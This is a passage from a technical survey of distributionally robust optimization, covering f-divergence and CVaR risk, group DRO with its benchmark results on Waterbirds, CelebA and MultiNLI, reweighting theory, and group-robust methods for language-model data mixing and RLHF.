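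For the chi-square divergence with $f(s)=(s-1)^2$, one can solve for $\lambda$ instead:

$$\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The worst-case weight of an example is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds $\eta$, and examples with losses below $\eta$ get no weight. (Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of ½ in their chi-square divergence, so a radius of $\rho$ here is a radius of $\rho/2$ in their papers.)

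When all the weights stay non-negative, the worst risk has a simpler form. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive it from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Write $\bar\ell$ for the mean loss and $s_\ell$ for the standard deviation of the losses. Since the ratios average 1, the increase in risk is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(r_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\ \le\ \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(r_i-1)^2\Big)^{1/2}s_\ell\ \le\ \sqrt\rho\,s_\ell.$$

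Both inequalities are equalities when

$$r_i=1+\sqrt\rho\,\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s_\ell}.$$

If none of these ratios is negative, the worst risk is therefore $\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,s_\ell$.

The four-example regression has losses 0, 0, 0 and 4, with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt3$. At $\rho=1/3$ the worst risk is $1+\sqrt{1/3}\cdot\sqrt3=2$. The ratios are 2/3 for the first three examples and 2 for the fourth, so the weights are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The optimal $\eta$ in the dual is $-2$, which is below every loss. The formula is exact up to $\rho=3$, where all the weight is on the fourth example and the risk is 4.

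With other losses the formula fails at a smaller radius. For losses 0, 2, 2 and 4, it would need a negative weight on the first example at any radius above 0.5. At $\rho=1$ the formula gives 3.41, but the true worst-case risk is 3.33. The best $\eta$ is 4/3, so the example with zero loss falls below it and gets zero weight.

Penalizing the standard deviation of the loss directly would give a similar method, but the standard deviation is generally not convex in the parameters. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the robust risk is a maximum of weighted averages of the losses, so it is convex whenever the loss is. They let the radius shrink like $1/n$ to get a better estimate of the ordinary risk. A modeller who wants to guard against a real change in the data keeps the radius fixed.

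Training against reweighting also shifts the model in a different direction from training against moved inputs. On the four examples, the 2-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 lowers the slope from 1.27 to 1.22. The chi-square ball with $\rho=1/3$ raises it from 1.27 to 1.29, because the fourth example, which pulls the slope upwards, gets more weight.

An optimistic approach uses the distribution in the ball with the lowest risk instead of the highest. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) notes that this changes the sign of the standard-deviation term. In the regression, the risk at $\rho=1/3$ is then $1-1=0$, and the fourth example gets zero weight, which is right if its label is a typing error.

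### Conditional value at risk

Another way to restrict the weights is to cap them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, a measure that comes from finance, is the worst risk when no example's weight may exceed $1/\alpha$ times its original weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{0\le r_i\le1/\alpha}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1.$$

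The adversary gives the largest allowed weight to the examples with the highest losses until it has no weight left to distribute. If $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the result is the average loss of the worst $\alpha n$ examples. In the regression it is 2 at $\alpha=1/2$, the average of 4 and 0, and 4 at $\alpha=1/4$. CVaR fits the f-divergence definition with an $f$ that is 0 between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and infinite elsewhere. Its dual needs only one number:

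$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

### Subpopulations that nobody has labelled

Duchi and Namkoong interpret the capped weights as subpopulations. A distribution satisfies the cap exactly when the data are a mixture in which that distribution has a share of at least $\alpha$. A low CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ guarantees a low average loss on every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data, even if nobody knows which examples belong to it.

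The other balls give a similar guarantee. A subpopulation with share $s$ gives each of its members $1/s$ times the original weight and everyone else none. Its chi-square divergence from the whole is

$$s\Big(\frac1s-1\Big)^2+(1-s)=\frac{1-s}{s},$$

and its Kullback-Leibler divergence is $\ln(1/s)$. The radius must be at least this large to cover it.

| Smallest subpopulation covered | CVaR level | Chi-square radius | Kullback-Leibler radius |
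|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 99 | 4.61 |

The chi-square ball also contains distributions that the CVaR set in the same row excludes. With a radius of 9, the weight of one example in ten thousand can grow by a factor of about 300, to 3 percent of the total, while CVaR at 0.1 allows a factor of at most 10. Duchi and Namkoong show that any f-divergence risk is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, but they describe working out the exact link between the radius and the size of the subpopulation as challenging.

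One of their examples estimates a mean when the data come from several hidden groups. Suppose 90 percent of the data scatter around 0 and 10 percent around 10. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 1. The CVaR estimate uses no group labels, but as $\alpha$ shrinks it moves towards 5, the midpoint, where the larger of the two groups' errors is smallest.

In their simulations, the robust models gave up some average performance for better performance in the tail. One simulation used 2,000 training points from a linear rule that changed in the roughly 5 percent of cases where one feature was unusually large. The robust models had a slightly higher average loss than ordinary training but a lower 90th-percentile loss. Another simulation trained classifiers on 100 points, with a tenth of the labels flipped, and then rotated the true labelling rule at test time. Ordinary training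 had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest after large rotations. Without the flipped labels, the rotated rule would produce input-label pairs that had zero probability in training, so no chi-square ball would contain the new distribution.

The modeller still has to choose the radius. Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data by label value into five groups, holding out a fifth of each, and keeping the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. This heuristic works best when the hidden subpopulations differ in their labels.

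### Small changes to the inputs

An f-divergence ball around the sample gives no protection against adversarial examples, because the robust risk depends only on the model's losses at the training inputs. The cubic

$$\hat y=x+\tfrac13(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

passes through all four points of the regression. Its losses are zero, so its worst risk over an f-divergence ball of any radius is zero. But the curve is steep at $x=4$, and moving that input to 4.5 changes the prediction from 6 to 8.9.

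| Model | Worst risk, chi-square ball with $\rho=1/3$ | Adversarial risk, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat y=x$ | 2 | 1.75 |
| Cubic through all four points | 0 | 2.73 |

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, also set f-divergence balls aside for adversarial robustness because the worst distribution must be able to leave the training points. They study sets of distributions that allow both moving and reweighting those points.

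Conversely, raising the share of night scenes from 10 to 10.1 percent, which moved the distribution outside the infinity-Wasserstein ball, gives a chi-square divergence of only about 0.00001.

### Why the 0-1 loss cancels the effect

Users of a classifier usually care about its error rate, which is its average 0-1 loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under this loss, f-divergence DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary training, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. Under that condition, reweighting doesn't change which classifier is best.

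Suppose a classifier has error rate $e$. All its errors have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by treating them differently, and because $f$ is convex, giving them all the same ratio uses the least divergence. The same is true of the correct predictions, so the adversary only chooses the total weight $q$ to give the errors. Now take a second classifier with a higher error rate $e'$. If $e'\ge q$, its error rate is at least $q$ without any reweighting. If $e'<q$, raising the weight of its errors to $q$ uses less divergence than it does for the first classifier, so the adversary can raise the weight further. The second classifier therefore has the higher worst-case error.

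For the chi-square divergence, the variance formula gives the worst-case error directly, since a variable that is 1 with probability $e$ and 0 otherwise has variance $e(1-e)$:

$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}.$$

At $\rho=0.25$, an error rate of 0.1 becomes $0.1+0.5\times0.3=0.25$, and an error rate of 0.2 becomes $0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.4$, so the order is unchanged. The formula reaches 1 at an error rate of 0.8, so all classifiers with error rates of 0.8 or higher tie.

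CVaR has the same weakness. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that under the 0-1 loss, a deterministic classifier with error rate $e$ has a CVaR of $\min(1,e/\alpha)$. A single classifier with 90 percent accuracy therefore has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=0.1$, because the worst tenth of the data consists entirely of its errors. Choosing predictions at random can lower the CVaR. Suppose five classifiers each have 90 percent accuracy, at most one of them is wrong on any example, and one is picked at random for each prediction. The average accuracy is still 90 percent, but no example has an expected error above 0.2, so the CVaR is 0.2. The paper's method trains such a collection by boosting, which fits each new classifier to a reweighted version of the data.

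The argument for deterministic classifiers assumes that every example's loss is either 0 or 1, so that the average loss determines the worst-case risk. This fails with squared loss. A model with losses 0, 0, 0 and 4 has an average loss of 1 and a worst-case risk of 2 at $\rho=1/3$, while a model with a loss of 1.2 on every example has 1.2 for both. Ordinary training therefore selects the first model and DRO selects the second. The argument also assumes that the adversary can reweight each example freely. If it must give all examples in a category the same ratio, as in the version that Hu and colleagues propose, two classifiers with equal error rates can have different worst-case risks. The argument also fails for a Wasserstein adversary, whose success depends on how close each example lies to the decision boundary.

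Hu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that DRO helps networks trained on cross-entropy, even though that loss takes many values. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the robust problem for the usual surrogate losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a model with a single output, any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. This is because the reweighting multiplies each example's gradient by an increasing function of its loss, which a different loss function could also do. For example, with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ at margin $m$ and the Kullback-Leibler adversary with $\lambda=1$, the weight is proportional to $1+e^{-m}$. Multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by $1+e^{-m}$ gives $-e^{-m}$, the slope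 of the exponential loss. Both losses are surrogates for the error rate on the training distribution, and the exponential loss is more sensitive to outliers.

Their experiments were consistent with this result. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5, and the robust classifiers had a higher test error than ordinary ones on all eight. The robust classifier's error was 11.5 percent on MNIST, compared with 10.0 percent for the ordinary one, and 30.8 percent compared with 25.2 percent on a dataset of satellite images, although on one dataset the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. By the theorem, a higher error rate also means a higher worst-case error over the ball.

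The steeper loss is less of a problem in regression, because the squared loss used for training is often the loss that users care about. In those cases, a model with a lower worst-case squared loss is more robust in the sense that matters to users.

### Networks that fit every example

Large networks can drive the loss on every training example to zero, as the cubic did. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so the robust objective has the same minimizers as the ordinary one. Which minimizer training finds depends on the path it takes, and reweighting might still change that path.

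Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in several settings, generalized reweighting leads to essentially the same model as empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training. Generalized reweighting includes any method that gives each example a weight at every step and follows the gradient of the weighted loss, which covers fixed weights and the usual implementations of f-divergence DRO.

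The proof is short for a linear model with squared loss. The gradient for example $i$ is a multiple of its input $x_i$, so every update is a linear combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. The parameters therefore always equal their initial values plus such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point of this form fits all the labels. Any reweighting method whose training loss goes to zero must converge to that point, and so must ordinary training.

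They extend the result in three directions:

- For wide fully connected networks trained on squared loss, the predictions of the reweighted and the ordinary model at any test input differ by an amount that vanishes as the width grows. The proof requires each example's weight to settle at a positive value.
- For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the classifier with the largest margin, whatever the weights.
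- A penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters makes the weights matter only if it is strong enough to spoil the fit. If the wide network's training loss on the regression task still ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions stay within about $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ordinary model's.

As a check, they trained a 784-parameter linear model on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and a method that adapts each digit's weight all converged to the same parameters. Adding a weak penalty did not change this, but a penalty a hundred times stronger made the three models differ and kept their training losses from going to zero.

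These results describe the end of training, but the weights can matter a good deal before then. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. They explain this with a simplified model in which the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label matrix. Distinctions between rare classes are weak there, and the weights compensate. In their model, as in Zhai and colleagues' theorems, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution.

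In a small study on CIFAR-10, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), the effect of the weights faded as training went on, and a penalty on the size of the parameters restored part of it. Because the effect fades, stopping training early is a possible remedy, but Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not beat ordinary training by a significant margin even with early stopping.

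The theory treats very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training, but practical networks may not behave this way. For classification with neural networks, it covers only training with a penalty. It also requires positive weights, which excludes some of the methods in this section, such as CVaR, which gives zero weight to every example outside the worst fraction. The argument does not apply to models too small to fit every example, such as the regression with a single slope, which moved from 1.27 to 1.29. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) surveys related work that found weights to have less effect on larger models than on smaller ones. The paper itself deals with retraining only a network's last layer, where there can be more examples than parameters and the weights still change the solution.

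Zhai and colleagues suggest replacing the logistic loss, which decays exponentially with the margin, with one that decays polynomially, so that the final direction of a linear classifier depends on the weights. Other losses require larger margins on small classes. Zhai and colleagues also suggest collecting more data or starting from a pretrained network, because in their theorems the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point. Adversarial training also changes the training examples, so a network that fits every original image can still have large losses on the perturbed ones.

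## Group DRO and worst-group performance

An f-divergence adversary may put extra weight on any example it chooses. In group DRO, the modeller first divides the data into $m$ groups, and the adversary may change only how much each group counts. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}.$$

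Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's risk on group $g$. The risk under a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$, which never exceeds the largest $L_g(\theta)$ and equals it when that group has all the weight. Hence

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The worst case is always a single group, and a group that makes up 1 percent of the data counts as much as one that makes up 90 percent.

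If the four-example regression is divided into the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the group losses are 0 and 2, so the worst-case risk is 2. The adversary can't raise the risk to 4, because it can't give the fourth example more weight than the third. It could if the fourth example were its own group, so the worst-case risk depends on how the modeller draws the groups. Fitting the slope to the worst group raises the slope from 1.27 to 1.32 and lowers that group's loss from 0.76 to 0.72.

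In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prefer groups to divergence balls because a large ball trains the model against implausible distributions. In one of their datasets, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 images. A chi-square ball needs a radius of about 85 to include the uniform distribution over that group, and a ball that large also includes the uniform distribution over any other 56 images, including the 56 with the highest losses. With groups, the adversary can only reweight the groups the modeller defined.

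### The online algorithm

Computing every group's loss before each update would be slow on a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group, starting from equal weights, and repeat three steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
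3. Update the model with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x,y)$.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and the model then takes larger steps on their examples. Suppose we hold the regression model at $\hat y=x$ and apply the second step to both group losses at once, with $\eta_q=0.1$. The weight of the group {3, 4} rises from 0.5 to 0.55 after one update, 0.88 after ten and 0.98 after twenty. In real training the model also improves on that group, so the group's weight grows more slowly. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

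For convex losses, they prove that the average of the first $T$ parameter vectors has an expected worst-group risk within

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

of the best possible, where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ bound the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The factor $m$ appears because each step observes one group out of $m$, and the proof multiplies that observation by $m$ to make it unbiased. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes the procedure as a game in which gradient descent chooses the model and Hedge, a standard method for weighting options by their past results, chooses the group weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters. Each epoch takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary stochastic gradient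 descent.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, training with suitable fixed group weights can replace the game, although finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. In the regression, the weights are 0 and 1. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, and every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

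### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

The experiments concern spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in most of the training data but have no real connection to it. Each group combines a label with a misleading attribute.

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.
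- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

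Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Regularization | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
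| Waterbirds | early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, both methods reached at least 99 percent training accuracy on every group. Even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, so the DRO objective had almost nothing left to reduce, as in the reweighting that Zhai and colleagues analysed. The networks failed on the small groups because they generalized worse there, which group DRO does not address directly. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points even though both networks fitted the training set perfectly.

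When strong regularization keeps a network from fitting all its training data, the training method affects which groups it fits well. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on the squared parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which was enough to prevent a perfect fit. Ordinary training then fit the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7 percent. Group DRO kept it at 97.5 percent, and most of that accuracy carried over to test images. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, but stopping after three epochs did.

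The regularized rows overstate group DRO's advantage over ordinary training, because strong regularization made ordinary training much worse on the two image datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time separately for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7 to 91.4 percent on Waterbirds, from 47.8 to 88.9 on CelebA and from 66.4 to 77.7 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

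These tuned results include a correction for group size. Small groups overfit more, so the method adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples before taking the maximum over groups. With $C=2$, the best value in the Waterbirds experiment, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the largest group. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

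Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups are not exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with an attribute for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when training with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

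### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler way to protect small groups is to give every group the same number of examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with two ways to do this. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each batch is balanced on average. The paper also tested balancing by class alone, which requires no group labels during training. Besides the three datasets above, it used CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or not and grouped by whether they mention an identity such as gender, race or religion. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

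| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Subsampled classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighted classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

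Group DRO is clearly ahead only on MultiNLI. Subsampling took about a seventh of the time per epoch and trained on only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Ordinary training also did far better here than in the 2019 experiments, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tried a wider range of learning rates and batch sizes. Every method in the table used group labels to choose among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10.4 points and group DRO lost 14.9. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

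MultiNLI may differ from other benchmarks because negation words appear in only a small share of its sentences. A classifier has to learn other features anyway, so removing the correlation between negation words and the contradiction label would help little. Subsampling to remove it also leaves only about 9,000 of the 206,175 sentence pairs.

Subsampling also depends less on regularization. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, it lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighted groups lost 12. A possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues' theorems cover positive weights, whereas subsampling gives discarded examples a weight of zero. Another possible explanation, from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), is that large models tend towards solutions that memorize few examples. A network that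 relies on the background in Waterbirds has to memorize only the 5 percent of birds in the wrong place. With balanced groups it would have to memorize half, so this tendency would no longer favor relying on the background.

Class balancing can also hurt worst-group accuracy. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, trained without early stopping and found that worst-group accuracy under class reweighting collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, ending no better than with no balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the small group within the rarer class, whose examples recur constantly. Subsampling by class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it cuts the number of images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

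*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that the algorithms improved robustness only for some kinds of shift. It also found that choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, works surprisingly well. This softens the conclusion about model selection.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary networks already learn the right features but weight them badly. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

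Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. It needs group labels only for that set. The table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, from their comparison.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
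| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied DFR, which retrains only the last layer, to features from group DRO and from ordinary training, and got similar results. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mostly from how its last layer weights the features rather than from better features.

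Later work found limits to DFR. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested it on images that combine digits and photographs, with the digits perfectly correlated with the label in training. DFR raised accuracy from 49.2 to 68.1 percent, well short of the 87.8 percent baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues had already noted that a perfect correlation with a very simple feature is hard for DFR to handle. On skin-lesion images, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that DFR improved worst-group performance but did not remove every spurious correlation.

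Retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trace most of this gain to better group balance in the held-out data. When the balance was the same as in training, retraining did not help. They also found that two methods that work without group labels balance the groups indirectly, by balancing classes or by giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

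All these comparisons rely on having enough minority examples for tuning. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a harder setting, with little data, very strong correlations and validation sets with the same imbalance as the training data. With so few minority examples, choosing hyperparameters became unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally beat group DRO and DFR, and the most consistent one added altered images to the training set to break the correlation. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to already biased networks, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout fine-tuning, so the study does not test the original procedure.

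### Group weights in adversarial training

Group DRO uses group labels to reweight the groups and leaves the inputs unchanged. Adversarial training perturbs every input without group labels, but keeps the group proportions fixed. In the regression, an adversary that can both reweight the groups and perturb the inputs raises the risk to 3.25, the same value as in the WARDEN example.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) combines group reweighting with adversarial perturbation for arbitrary groups. For each example, its algorithm finds the point with the highest penalized loss, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues. It then averages these losses by group, updates the group weights multiplicatively and takes a gradient step on the model.

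A more common combination uses the classes as groups, because adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. On CIFAR-10, *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports an average error under attack of 56.4 percent and a worst-class error of 82.7 percent. On SVHN, a dataset of street-number digits, the figures are 46.4 and 73.7 percent. The natural objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{y}\ \mathbb E_{x\mid y}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big],$$

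which is group DRO with the adversarial loss in place of the ordinary one. It adds the changes in class proportions that an infinity-Wasserstein ball excludes when labels cannot move. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), a method called WAT optimizes for the worst class with no-regret dynamics, the family of algorithms to which the procedure of Sagawa and colleagues belongs. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) instead derives the worst-case class weights in closed form.

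Reweighting classes can raise the worst class's robust accuracy, but it can also lower the average considerably. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) raised the weight of each class whose accuracy was below the mean and lowered the weight of the others. This reduced the gap between average and worst-class robust accuracy from more than 30 points to about 15. But the average fell from 48.8 to 40.2 percent, so the worst class rose only from under 19 percent to about 25.

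*To be Robust or to be Fair* separates mistakes on clean images from boundary errors, in which the model is right on the clean image but the attack changes its prediction. Giving a class more weight traded one kind of error for the other within that class, and it did not reduce the worst class's boundary error. A larger perturbation budget for that class did. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts the attack strength for each class and reports worst-class accuracy 5 to 10 points higher than other methods.

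### Language models

Developers of language models can use group DRO to choose how much training text comes from each source. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes an earlier method, DoReMi, which treats each domain of text as a group. DoReMi trains a small model with group DRO, resamples the dataset to match the adversary's domain weights, and trains a larger model on that fixed mixture. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a suitable fixed mixture is guaranteed to exist only for convex losses, so the case for fixing the mixture has to rest on experiments.

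*GRAPE* (2025) starts from the tasks the model should eventually do well. It adjusts one set of weights over domains and another over target tasks, and the group DRO part gives more weight to the tasks improving most slowly. It uses the rate of improvement instead of raw loss, which can stay high on some tasks simply because the text is hard to predict.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) addresses a related problem in the weight update. It smooths each group's loss over time, so large losses from early in training could still influence the weights much later. It therefore divides each smoothed loss by the average for the current batch, weighted by group size. Two equally common groups with smoothed losses of 2 and 1 get signals of 1.33 and 0.67, and the signals would be the same if both losses were ten times smaller. *CTC-DRO* (2025) applies group DRO to speech recognition to reduce differences in accuracy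 between languages.

In preference training, the groups are sets of annotators, the people whose judgements the model learns from. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons of answers and trains the language model to score well on it. A large group of annotators can then dominate a small one that disagrees with it. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) optimizes a worst-group objective without a reward model by reweighting the groups in a loss computed directly on the comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF instead fits a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the reward of the group whose reward is lowest.

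Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, show that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the group with the lowest reward is also a minority. Their method learns traits shared across the groups' judgements instead of fitting each reward model separately, so a small group can benefit from the others' data. Across several language tasks, it improved the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 percent.

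## Over-pessimism and sensitivity to outliers

Group DRO, like the other formulations so far, treats the training examples as correct and prepares the model for distributions built from them. This can lead to over-pessimism, where the ambiguity set contains distributions that never occur and the model loses accuracy without any benefit. Some training examples may also be errors, which tend to have high losses, and a worst-case objective puts most of its weight on high losses.

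Over-pessimism and sensitivity to outliers can occur separately. If the data are clean but the ball is too large, a smaller radius solves the problem. If the data contain errors, even a radius of zero only brings back ordinary training, which still fits the errors, though with less emphasis.

### Distributions that never occur

If the data never shift, minimizing the worst-case risk can raise the ordinary risk for no benefit. In the earlier linear regression with unlimited data, it raised the ordinary risk from 1.00 to 1.33.

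Ambiguity sets that constrain only a few moments, like Scarf's, include implausible distributions no matter how much data we have. Suppose we know only that a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and we want the probability that it reaches 3. The worst distribution with those moments puts mass 0.1 at 3 and 0.9 at $-1/3$, so the worst-case probability is 0.1, about 74 times the probability under a standard normal distribution. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that such sets are too large even when the limits on the moments are almost exact.

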